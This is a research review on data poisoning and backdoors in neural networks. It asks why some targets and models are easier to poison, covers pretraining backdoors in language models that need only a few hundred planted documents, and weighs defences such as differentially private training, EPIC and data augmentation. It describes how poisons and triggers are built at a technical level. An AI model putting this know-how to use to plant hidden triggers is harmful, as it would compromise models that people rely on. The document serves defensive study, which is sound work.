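A target can be far from the boundary in each trained network and still be vulnerable, because the clean data may not determine which side of the boundary it belongs on. Disagreement between training runs is evidence of this, and an attacker can exploit it. Suppose inputs lie on a line and the target is at 0.5. If the boundary is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51 in each run, the trained networks misclassify the target half the time, and its average distance from the boundary is 0.005. If the boundary is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the error rate is the same but the average distance is 0.15, thirty times as large.

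The poisoning distance is closer to a geometric measure, but it measures changes in the weights instead of the pixels. In a linear classifier with weights w, changing the label of a target x with score s requires moving the weights by at least |s|/‖x‖ or the input by at least |s|/‖w‖. For inputs of equal length, both distances rank targets in the same order. The rankings can differ in a deep network, because an image can be sensitive to changes in the weights but insensitive to changes in its pixels.

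A direct test would measure each target's margin in clean networks, as Paiton and colleagues did for ordinary test images, and compare it with attack success. Xu and colleagues did not make this comparison.

### Rare images and their few supporters

Some test images depend on very few training examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of training example i on test image j as

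Pr[h(xⱼ) = yⱼ with i in the training set] − Pr[h(xⱼ) = yⱼ without i],

where h is the trained network and the probabilities cover the randomness of training. An example's influence on itself is its memorisation score. They estimated these values for CIFAR-100 by training 4,000 ResNet-50 networks on random 70% subsets of the data, then comparing the networks that had seen an example with those that had not.

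Feldman and Zhang found that for 888 of the 10,000 test images, at least one memorised training image raised the chance of a correct label by 15 percentage points or more. For 774 of the 888, only one training image had an effect that large. Most of the training-test pairs were unusual images that looked alike, and some were near-duplicates. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the influential training images, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 points, almost entirely because of those images.

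They did not test poisoning, but a target with a single supporter is plausibly easier to poison, because few clean examples oppose a change in its label. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) offers theoretical support. It conjectures that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no learner with N training examples can withstand more than about N/n poisons aimed at that input. With 50,000 training examples and constants ignored, an input that takes 100 examples to learn could withstand around 500 poisons, and one that takes 5,000 could withstand around 10. If the correct label depends on one particular training image, a random sample must include a large part of the dataset to have a good chance of containing that image, so n is large and a handful of poisons might be enough.

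Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for several simple problems. In one of them, every input has an unrelated label that the learner can only memorise. With 10,000 possible inputs and 50,000 training examples, each input appears about five times, and the attacker needs to change only those copies. This attacker can insert and remove examples freely, so the proof does not carry over to clean-label attacks.

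*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, links atypical examples to poisoning. But the backdoor research it cites for this is about selecting difficult training images to carry the poison, not about whether difficult test images make easy targets.

*Datamodels* (2022) estimated how many training images the classification of an ordinary target depends on. For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, it fitted a linear model that uses the list of images in the training set to predict how well a network will classify the test image. Retraining without the images that mattered most in the linear model usually confirmed its prediction. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer chosen training images was enough to cause misclassification, and for a fifth it took fewer than 40. These numbers are upper limits, because a better choice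 of images might do the same with fewer.

Mislabelling training images did more damage than removing them. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 training images chosen for that target was enough to flip the prediction. The most influential training images generally looked like the target, including those from other classes that pushed the prediction the wrong way. In ordinary training, a target's predicted label therefore depends heavily on a few images that resemble it.

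## Experiments that vary the size of the network

Networks may differ in how easily an attacker can poison them, just as targets do, and spare capacity is an obvious suspect. Researchers use the word "capacity" for at least four things:

- Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights.
- Width is the number of units or filters in each layer. Doubling it roughly quadruples the parameter count, because the weights connect each layer to the next.
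- Flexibility is how freely a model of a given size can bend its decision boundary. Weaker regularisation increases it, as does a shorter length scale in a kernel model.
- Training length is the number of updates. A network that stops early has as many weights as one that trains to the end, but it has fitted fewer individual examples.

These can change separately. A kernel classifier, for instance, has one coefficient per training example whatever its length scale.

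Before running experiments, it is unclear whether more capacity should help the attacker or the defender. A backdoor with wrong labels adds a rule for the network to learn, so spare capacity should help the attacker. In a targeted clean-label attack, a network with plenty of capacity might fit the poisons without changing its prediction on the target, which would help the defender.

### Width and accuracy on clean data

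Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when training tolerates poison, and their guarantees need a network that is neither too narrow nor too wide. They studied two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aₛ · max(0, wₛ·x),

where the output weights aₛ are fixed at +1 or −1 and training adjusts only the wₛ, in one pass over n examples. Inputs have length 1, and the classes must be separable with margin γ in the feature space of the infinitely wide network's neural tangent kernel.

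In one of their three settings, the attacker shifts the training inputs and leaves the labels alone. If S is the sum of the lengths of all the shifts, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for widths in the range

(ln(n/δ) + ln²n) / γ⁸ ≲ m ≲ (n ln⁴n + n ln²(n/δ)) / (γ⁴S²),

where ≲ ignores constant factors. The average test error over the course of training is then of order 1/(γ²√n), apart from logarithms.

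With n = 50,000, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.5 and all unstated factors equal to 1, the lower limit is about 33,500 units. The upper limit depends on the total shift S, and the theorem restricts each shift to about γ/√d, or 0.009 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. An attacker with 500 poisons can therefore reach a total of only 4.5, which puts the upper limit at about 550 million units, so high that it hardly matters at ordinary poison budgets. To bring it down to 70,000, the attacker would have to alter about 44,000 of the 50,000 images.

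The upper limit also comes from the method of proof. Wang and colleagues bound the effect of a shift on the loss by a worst case that grows with √m, so the bound loosens as the network widens. They point out that this does not prove that very wide networks fail.

In another setting, every training example may be shifted, but each shift must be smaller than about 1/√(md), so doubling the shift cuts the maximum permitted width to a quarter. The third setting involves random label flips, and it is uncertain how the permitted share of flipped labels depends on width. According to the paper's discussion, this share falls as 1/m, but the limit in the printed theorem does not contain m. In the formula on Wang and colleagues' conference poster, the share falls as 1/√m for wide networks.

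Wang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with widths from 10 to 100,000. Test accuracy rose with width over the whole range when the training data was clean, but when it was poisoned, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell in all three settings. Poor training of very wide networks is unlikely to fully explain the fall, since networks of the same widths kept improving when trained on clean data.

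Somepalli and colleagues did not see the decline that Wang and colleagues found. Test error with 20% label noise kept falling as ResNet-18 widened in Somepalli and colleagues' double-descent experiments, but those networks had at most 64 filters in their first layers, so the decline may begin in wider networks.

The attacks in these experiments were meant to lower clean accuracy. To make the clean-label poisons, Wang and colleagues trained a model on clean data and then moved the training images in directions that would increase a modified loss on that model. They chose this loss because the ordinary one uses much of the attacker's budget to make a few examples even more wrong. An attack on clean accuracy succeeds when it damages predictions on ordinary inputs, which validation can detect, whereas a hidden backdoor must leave those predictions largely unchanged. The experiments are therefore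 evidence that extreme width can make damage less local, but they do not show that it makes backdoors or targeted attacks more successful.

### How quickly a classifier learns a backdoor

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, varied flexibility and measured backdoors directly. They introduced the poisons gradually, by choosing the weights w that minimise

L(clean data; w) + β·L(poisons; w) + λ‖w‖².

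At β = 0 the classifier ignores the poisons, and at β = 1 it treats them like any other example. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images, computed with the attacker's label, against β. A steep fall means that the classifier learns the backdoor while the poisons still have little weight. The slope at β = 0, which measures this speed, comes from the same calculation as an influence function, a standard estimate of how a training example affects a prediction. Cinà and colleagues rescale it as

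θ = −(2/π) · arctan(dL/dβ),

so that it lies between −1 and 1. If the loss initially falls at a rate of 1, θ is 0.5, and at a rate of 10 it is 0.94. For classifiers with a convex loss, the slope can be calculated from a clean model without training on the poisoned data.

The experiments tested linear classifiers and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel on pairs of classes, with 1,500 training images per pair, usually 10% of them poisoned. The classifiers worked directly on pixels for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used features from a pretrained network.

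Stronger regularisation and a wider kernel each slowed the learning of the backdoor. For the Gaussian kernel, Cinà and colleagues found combinations of regularisation strength and kernel width at which the classifier was accurate on clean images but mostly ignored the trigger. There were fewer such combinations when the trigger was larger or more visible.

The kernel is exp(−g·d²), where d is the distance between two images, so a smaller g makes it wider. On MNIST, g ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05. A trigger of 3 by 3 pixels moves an image by a distance of at most 3. At the smallest g, the kernel therefore gives a digit and its triggered copy a similarity of at least 0.996, so the classifier can hardly treat them differently without very large coefficients. At the largest g, the similarity can fall to 0.64. With a trigger of 6 by 6 pixels, it can fall to 0.98 at the smallest g and 0.17 at the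 largest.

Linear classifiers had to increase the length of their weight vector to learn the backdoor, as in the three-coordinate example, where the length grew from 1 to about 3.2. Kernel classifiers that were already flexible could learn the backdoor without such growth. Cinà and colleagues also looked up the training images that most influenced a prediction. Many of these images contained the trigger when the classifier was complex, but none did when it was simple.

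These results support the view that model flexibility helps backdoor attacks that use wrong labels, at least when the features are fixed. They do not show how regularisation affects the poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch, where Granziol and Flynn found that weight decay could help the attacker.

### Comparing architectures

Cinà and colleagues also compared two residual networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50, which has more than twice as many parameters. Both started from pretrained weights, so the comparison serves only as a contrast to training from scratch. The table gives the attack success rate on Imagenette, with clean accuracy in brackets.

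| Poisoned share | Epochs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% (95.9%) | 72.0% (97.8%) |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% (97.4%) | 80.7% (98.8%) |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% (95.7%) | 94.4% (98.3%) |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% (97.2%) | 95.1% (98.9%) |

The larger network was easier to backdoor in every row. At a poisoned share of 5%, using the larger network raised the attack's success rate by about 30 percentage points, while training five times as long raised it by about 10. At 15%, the success rate was close to its maximum and both effects were small.

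The larger network was also better at the ordinary task. It started from different pretrained features, which may make any new pattern easier to learn, including a trigger. Its depth and layer design differed too, so the table does not show that parameter count caused the difference. The slopes that Cinà and colleagues estimated with a small change in β were of little help, because they all lay between 0.995 and 1 while the attack success rates ranged from 42% to 95%.

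Saturation is a more serious problem in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which describes an attack on language models that exploits how they encode the position of words. The paper reports success rates close to 100% for every model size tested. A small model and a large one can both reach 100% even if one needs far fewer poisons, so an experiment on size has to use few enough poisons that the attack sometimes fails.

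For clean-label attacks, changing the architecture can also change the quality of the attack. Gradient matching normally aligns only the directions of the gradients, but Geiping and colleagues found that for small networks, especially thin ones, minimising the squared distance between the gradients can work better because it also accounts for their length. Their experiment with thin ResNets compares these two objectives and does not test whether thin networks are more vulnerable than wide ones. In a study that did test this with the same objective at every width, the attack may do badly on thin networks because the poisons are poorly designed for them, which would make those networks look more robust than they are.

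Their comparisons between architectures also use different training settings. The residual networks began with a learning rate of 0.1, while the six-layer network, MobileNetV2 and VGG-16 began with 0.01. Granziol and Flynn found that the learning rate alone can greatly change a backdoor's success, so such differences could easily mask an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

### Language models trained from scratch

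The widest range of sizes in a from-scratch experiment is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which covers language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computation well. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, inserted at random places. The two smallest sizes were also trained on half and on double the standard amount of text. With three random seeds for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, there were 72 models.

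Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when the text is unpredictable. They considered the attack successful if perplexity increased by more than 50.

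With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it did not work. The poisons' share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
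| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor also became effective at a similar stage of training in all the models, particularly with 500 poisons. At any stage, the models had been trained on the same number of poisons but very different amounts of clean text.

A "near-constant" number of poisons could still vary somewhat with model size. If the number needed lies between 100 and 250 at both ends of the range, it can differ by a factor of up to 2.5. If it also changes as a power of model size, the exponent over a 22-fold range must lie between about −0.3 and 0.3. This clearly rules out an attack that needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would have an exponent of 1, but a mild effect of size could remain. Training followed a similar course across model sizes, which makes a large part of that range of exponents unlikely.

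In the main series, larger models are trained on more data, so two effects might cancel. More clean text could dilute the poisons, while larger models could learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility, and the extra runs help to separate the two effects. A model with 600 million parameters and double the usual data was trained on about 24 billion tokens, and one with 2 billion parameters and half the usual data was trained on about 20 billion. The attack was about equally effective on both, although they differ more than threefold in size and little in data. This comparison covers only a small part of the range of sizes.

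Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. With poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning experiments, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference to the attack's success.

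The main result is limited as evidence about spare capacity because, with 20 training tokens per parameter, these models are not overparameterised. The experiment varies absolute size but keeps the ratio of parameters to data almost constant, so the larger models are no closer to interpolation than the smaller ones.

The backdoor is also simple. The random tokens differ from one poisoned document to the next, so memorising them would not help the model on a new prompt. It only has to learn that any token may follow the trigger. Souly and colleagues warn that more complex behaviour might require more poisoned documents, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

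Seddik and Seddik's formulas only partly match these results. Under the formulas, a 22-fold fall in the poisons' share would require a trigger 2.2 times as strong, even if the model learns its features. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase throughout, though it isn't clear what strength would mean for a phrase.

In the usual theoretical limit, very wide networks behave like kernel models with frozen features, so an experiment that widens a network may also reduce how much it learns its features. In Seddik and Seddik's model, a learned feature can help the attacker without closely matching the trigger. The learned detector dominates once its overlap with the trigger, as a fraction of the maximum, exceeds about π^(1/4), where π is the poisoned share of the class under attack. This threshold is about 0.32 when π is 1% and 0.1 when π is 0.01%.

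### Damage to clean performance in pretraining

A different measure of harm gives a different picture of scale. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data of which a share ε was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matched clean models. The relative increase followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

with an exponent a that was not a whole number. They used larger poison shares than most work on backdoors and did not measure attack success.

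The fractional exponent is surprising because a smooth model would give an exponent of 2. If a small share ε of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the weights started at the minimum of the clean loss, then the clean loss rises in proportion to ε². Using a hundredth as much poison would then cause a ten-thousandth of the increase in loss. Halder and colleagues prove that any smooth objective generally behaves this way near a well-defined minimum, and look for a mechanism that would produce a different exponent.

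Their solvable model is a linear regression with P parameters and D training examples, each of which carries information about one randomly chosen parameter. The strength U of a clean example has a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability t^(−q), so very strong examples are rare but not negligible. The learner cuts off values above a threshold τ. A higher threshold keeps more of the signal from rare, strong clean examples but also lets each poisoned example shift the fit more. The best threshold therefore depends on ε, and this dependence produces the fractional exponent.

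A rough calculation recovers the two exponents that Halder and colleagues derive. First let P and D grow in proportion, so that each parameter has only a limited number of examples. A poison hits a share of the parameters proportional to ε and moves each of them by about τ, which adds ετ² to the squared error. Cutting off strong clean examples affects a share τ^(−q) of the parameters. The sum ετ² + τ^(−q) is smallest when τ is of order ε^(−1/(q+2)), which gives

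Δ ∝ ε^(q/(q+2)).

Now suppose that the data are so plentiful that every parameter has a great many examples. The poisons then shift all the parameters by about ετ instead of hitting a few of them hard, and the cut-off shifts them by about τ^(−(q−1)). The squared error is the square of the combined shift, and the best threshold gives

Δ ∝ ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so reducing the poison share by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of about 16 in the first case and 460 in the second. A small share of poison is therefore relatively more harmful when there are many parameters compared with examples. The harm is then concentrated in the few parameters that a poison happens to hit, which somewhat resembles local damage around a memorised point. But the model is linear, and each parameter affects every test input that involves it.

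In the language models, both C and a increased with size at a matched point in training. Halder and colleagues describe this as greater sensitivity in larger models, but the two changes have opposite effects when ε is small. For example, if a small model had C = 1 and a = 0.8 and a large one had C = 2 and a = 1, poisoning would do more damage to the large model when ε is above about 3% and to the small one below that. The fitted values also drifted as training continued, so the result of comparing sizes depends on the point in training at which they are compared.

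The theory does not contradict the result of Souly and colleagues, because a backdoor can work without affecting performance on clean text. If the number of poisons stays fixed while the corpus grows, the poisoned fraction ε shrinks, and so does any general damage. The link between the solvable model and real pretraining is tentative. Halder and colleagues suggest, as a modelling hypothesis, that stopping training after a finite time acts like the threshold τ.

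### What a clean test would hold fixed

Studies of network size could easily miss a confounder, batch size, which is the number of examples that contribute to each update. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested language models that describe computer code, at a poison rate of 0.1%. The average attack success rate fell from above 80% with a batch size of 1 to below 5% with a batch size of 32. With a batch size of 1, each poisoned example produces its own update, but in a larger batch it is combined with clean examples. Larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass through the data, and one of the models performed poorly at its ordinary task with a batch size of 32, so undertraining may explain some of the fall. These models were not trained from scratch, but larger batches also combine poisoned examples with clean ones and reduce the number of updates in networks that are.

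Souly and colleagues also found that when they packed more poisons into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed, perhaps because the model had to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Large models often train with larger batches, different learning rates and more updates than small ones, and any of these differences could affect the result.

A controlled test of width would use one architecture with a fixed depth and vary the number of units per layer, from below the interpolation threshold to far above it. The clean training set, the number of poisons, the batch size and the data augmentation would stay the same. The learning rate and the scale of the initial weights would need to change with width to keep the amount of feature learning roughly constant.

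Training length is harder to control, because wide networks usually fit their data in fewer updates. If all the networks receive the same number of updates, the wide ones train for longer after fitting the poisons, but if they all stop at the same loss, the wide ones receive fewer updates. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the choice matters. A separate series of experiments could vary the amount of clean data at a fixed width.

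An experiment can use the same backdoor poisons at every width. For a clean-label attack, it should use poisons made separately for each width, with the best objective for that width. It should also test one common set of poisons at every width to show how much of any difference comes from the poisons' design. The experiment also needs networks of every width trained on clean data as controls, because some targets and triggered images receive the attacker's label without any poisoning.

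Comparing widths also requires many targets. When success rates are near 50%, a difference of 10 percentage points equals two standard errors with about 200 independent attempts at each width. Eight networks trained against the same target are not eight independent attempts, because success depends so much on the target. Using the same targets at every width would reduce the number of attempts needed.

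None of the experiments above meets all these conditions, and none measures decision regions alongside attack success. Somepalli and colleagues found that regions around mislabelled images become larger and smoother as a network widens. If attacks succeed because the target or triggered image falls inside such a region, attack success should change with the margins around those images when both are measured in the same networks. If only one of them changes with width, region size is probably not the cause.

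## Interventions that limit how closely a network fits single points

If poisoning works because a network can bend its decision boundary around individual training points, a network that cannot do this should be harder to attack. It should also do worse on rare but correctly labelled images, because networks have to fit those individually too. Defences that limit how closely a network fits single points can therefore be used to test this geometric explanation.

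Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, suggest that poisoning relies on a network's capacity to "gerrymander" its decision boundary around particular images, and that making the boundary more regular would prevent it. They based their defence on this explanation.

A drop in attack success only partly supports this idea. Clean-label poisons depend on being closely matched to the training procedure the attacker expects the victim to use. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues note in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) that most changes to training, even a new learning rate, can upset this match. An attack may therefore fail even if the network fits single points as closely as before.

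### Differentially private training

Differential privacy is a way of protecting the people whose records are in a dataset. It limits how much a training procedure M may depend on any one example. For any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible trained networks, it requires that

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting results for ε between 1 and 8.

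The usual method, DP-SGD, computes the gradient of the loss separately for each example in a random batch. It shortens (clips) any gradient above a fixed length, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise before updating the weights. Clipping limits how much one example can change the weights in a single step, and the noise hides much of the influence that remains.

The formal guarantee of differentially private training covers very few poisoned images. Suppose clean training has a 1% chance of producing a network that gives the target the attacker's label. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one poisoned image can raise this chance to at most 2.7%. Each additional image multiplies the limit by 2.7, so the limit for five images is above 100% and no longer constrains the attack. The attacks on CIFAR-10 typically use 500 poisoned images, so only experiments can show whether private training stops them.

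When Geiping and colleagues first tested gradient matching, they had to give up more than 20 percentage points of clean accuracy to hold attack success below 15%. Later tests found a similar or somewhat smaller loss of accuracy. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports that private training cut attack success from 25% to 2% and accuracy from 92.5% to 70.3% when networks trained for 40 epochs. With 200 epochs, attack success fell from 45% to 2% and accuracy from 95.0% to 80.7%. Borgnia and colleagues cut attack success from 90% to 1% and lost about 10 points of accuracy.

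Private training has since become more accurate. Mokhtari and colleagues describe earlier work that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 79.7%, with larger batches and a different form of normalisation among other changes. They did not test poisoning, so it is unclear whether the more accurate versions resist it as well as the earlier ones.

Much of the accuracy loss probably comes from learning features with noisy gradients rather than from losing rare examples. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, although pretraining may also have taught it about images that are rare in CIFAR-10.

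The noise also seems to provide most of the protection against poisons, a conclusion that Geiping and colleagues cite from a 2020 study by Hong and colleagues. Clipping does not stop the gradients of 500 poisons from pointing in the same direction.

Private training did not stop a simple backdoor in the 2021 study by Geiping and colleagues, who put a 4 by 4 pixel patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. With a small Firefox logo as the patch, private training raised attack success from 79.7% to 94.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 69.2%. With a noisy checkerboard, it lowered attack success from 69.9% to 50.2%.

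Yet *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports that private training cut the success rate of *Sleeper Agent*, the backdoor whose poisons do not contain the trigger, from 83.5% to 13.1%. The results probably differ because *Sleeper Agent* depends on finely tuned gradients, which noise can disrupt, whereas 2,500 images shared the logo, so a network can learn it without fitting any single image closely.

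### A penalty on input gradients

Granziol studied a penalty that discourages the loss from changing steeply with the pixels. The network minimises

L + (κ/2)·‖∇ₓL‖²,

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

In his kernel model, the penalty adds a term κG to the equation for the weights, where G depends on how steeply the similarities between inputs change. The effective degrees of freedom are then

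df(κ) = tr[K(K + λI + κG)⁻¹],

with the factor n absorbed into λ. This quantity measures, roughly, how many independent patterns in the labels the model can reproduce. It equals the number of training examples when the model interpolates, and falls as κ grows.

The penalty mainly suppresses patterns that change quickly from one input to the next. For a pattern of frequency ω, the model keeps the share

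k̂(ω) / (k̂(ω) + λ + κω²),

where k̂(ω) is the kernel's strength at that frequency. Take λ = 0.01, a slow pattern with k̂ = 1 and ω = 1, and a fast one with k̂ = 0.1 and ω = 5. Without the penalty, the model keeps 99% of the slow pattern and 91% of the fast one. With κ = 0.01, it keeps 98% and 28%, and the two patterns together account for 1.26 degrees of freedom instead of 1.90. A wrong label that contradicts all its neighbours consists largely of fast patterns, so the penalty makes it hard to fit. (Granziol calls this a high-pass filter, but a filter that keeps slow patterns is a low-pass one.)

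For an exponential kernel, Granziol describes the penalty as lengthening the length scale, with

ℓ²(effective) = ℓ² + cκ

for some positive constant c. He concludes that near-clone attacks, in which the poisons lie much closer than one length scale to the triggered input, become harder. That seems to be backwards, since a longer length scale makes the condition easier to meet.

A longer length scale can still weaken a backdoor, because the model is less able to treat an image differently with and without the trigger. If the trigger moves an image by 3 units, a poison affects the clean version of a triggered image about 1% as strongly as the triggered version when ℓ = 1, and 32% as strongly when ℓ = 2. Clean images with correct labels then counteract the poisons much more. Cinà and colleagues also found that wider kernels learned backdoors more slowly.

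In the theory, the kernel equation penalises the slope of the model's output f, but in the experiments, Granziol's networks were trained with a penalty on the slope of the loss. For squared error, the slope of the loss is (f − y)∇f, which is zero wherever the model fits a label exactly. The penalty used in the experiments can therefore make it harder for a network to reach interpolation, but it does not limit the slope of f at a training point that the network has already fitted. With a linear kernel, the theory's penalty on the slope of f is ordinary ridge regularisation, which can slightly help the attacker.

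On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stronger penalties reduced both clean accuracy and the success of Granziol's L-shaped trigger. Random crops and flips alone did not stop the attack, but combined with the penalty, they forced the attacker to poison a much larger share of the data. The penalty also worked against a backdoor that slightly warps the whole image, reducing attack success more than accuracy.

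Granziol also tested longer training with 2% of the data poisoned, using crops and flips as augmentation. The accuracies suggest that the dataset was CIFAR-10.

| κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

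The strongest penalty almost stopped the attack with 90 epochs of training, but with 450 epochs the attack succeeded 71% of the time. The penalty apparently delayed the backdoor more than it prevented it, which is hard to reconcile with Granziol's description of such networks as immune to poisoning.

He also concludes that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the evidence is slight. Longer training with a stronger penalty raised accuracy by 1.4 points at an attack success rate of 82%, but did not raise it at a rate of about 71%.

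### Removing isolated examples

Yang and colleagues developed EPIC, a defence that removes suspicious examples during training. They first trained networks on different combinations of poisons from the gradient matching attack, looking for the smallest set that was enough for the attack to work and without which the remaining poisons failed. When networks were trained from scratch, this set contained only 8% of the 500 poisons, or about 40 images. They explain that few images can match the target's gradient because the attacker can make only small changes to each one.

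This result fits poorly with the earlier ImageNet experiment, in which gradient matching still worked after a random half of the training data was removed. If an attack needs nearly all of a small set of poisons, losing half of them should usually stop it. The datasets differ, and it may also be that any of several sets of poisons is enough for the attack to work.

At different stages of training, the effective poisons lay among images of their own class, among images of the target's class, or between the two, so they were not outliers in the usual sense. Removing the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence mostly removed clean images.

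The effective poisons stood out by their gradients. During training, each poison's gradient moved away from those of other examples in its class and towards the target's. The poisons started from different images, so their gradients took different paths and also differed from one another.

EPIC uses this isolation to choose which examples to remove. After a warm-up period, it picks representative examples in each class, called medoids, so that every other example's gradient is close to a medoid's. It assigns each example to the nearest medoid and removes any medoid that represents only itself. If four examples had one-dimensional gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, the best two medoids would be the examples at 1.1 and 5.0, and EPIC would remove the one at 5.0. It repeats the procedure every few epochs, using gradients with respect to the input of the last layer to save time.

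On 100 sets of poisons for CIFAR-10, EPIC cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. In a milder setting with fewer medoids, 2.3% of attacks succeeded and accuracy was 92.5%. Against Sleeper Agent, EPIC cut the success rate from 78.5% to 11.6%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%.

Yang and colleagues also prove that if removing the examples changes the overall gradient only slightly, training loss falls much as it would on the full data. This guarantee does not protect rare images, which may contribute little to the overall gradient.

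EPIC comes close to testing the geometric explanation directly, because it removes the examples that a network would have to fit individually. The results are good evidence that the attack depends on a few such examples. They are weaker evidence about what those examples do to the decision regions, since removing the effective poisons would stop the attack however it worked. An isolated gradient also does not imply that a poison has a small region around it in image space.

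### Noise, mixed images and simulated poisons

Other defences keep all the training images but alter them. In *Friendly Noise*, Liu and colleagues start from the observation that effective poisons sit in small regions of image space where the training loss is unusually high. The loss is high only relative to nearby versions of the same image, so this is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that effective poisons do not have the highest losses overall.

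After five epochs of training, the defence searches for the largest change to each training image that leaves the network's output nearly the same. It adds this change permanently, and adds new random noise each time the network is trained on the image. The random noise can change each pixel by as much as the attacker did, up to 16 brightness levels. It does not cancel the attacker's change, because the two are nearly perpendicular in 3,072 dimensions. The random noise probably works because a poisoned image's gradient is very sensitive to the image's exact pixel values.

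Liu and colleagues compared several defences against 20 gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.5% | |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 60% | 92.0% | 2 h 37 min |
| Private training | 5% | 75.7% | 38 min |
| Training on simulated poisons | 0% | 91.3% | 4 h 30 min |
| EPIC | 0% | 90.0% | 48 min |
| *Friendly Noise* | 0% | 91.5% | 37 min |

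With only 20 attacks, an observed success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The optimised part of *Friendly Noise* may also be unnecessary. Uniform random noise alone, at twice the strength, stopped all 20 attacks too, with an accuracy of 91.6%.

Borgnia and colleagues used stronger data augmentation. Their main method, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions:

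x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% dog and 30% bird is labelled 70% dog and 30% bird. This trains the network to change its output gradually between training images, which should remove small decision regions around single points. CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area.

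Mixup reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 45%, but a backdoor attack that added a visible patch to every training image of one class succeeded 100% of the time with or without mixup. CutMix reduced the backdoor's success rate to 36% and raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%, because the network could no longer rely on the patch to recognise the class. Against gradient matching, CutMix reduced the success rate only to 75%.

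The results make more sense if each augmentation damages a different part of an attack. Blending two images, as mixup does, leaves a faint patch in place, while pasting a rectangle can cut the patch up or cover it. If both attacks depended on small pockets, mixup should have weakened both.

The 2021 defence by Geiping and colleagues trains the network on simulated poisons. It randomly assigns most images in each batch as poisons and the rest as targets, then alters the poisons so that they would push the network to mislabel the targets. The network then trains on the whole batch with the correct labels. In 20 trials with networks trained from scratch, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 0% for gradient matching, and from 69.5% to 10% for the look-ahead method of Huang and colleagues.

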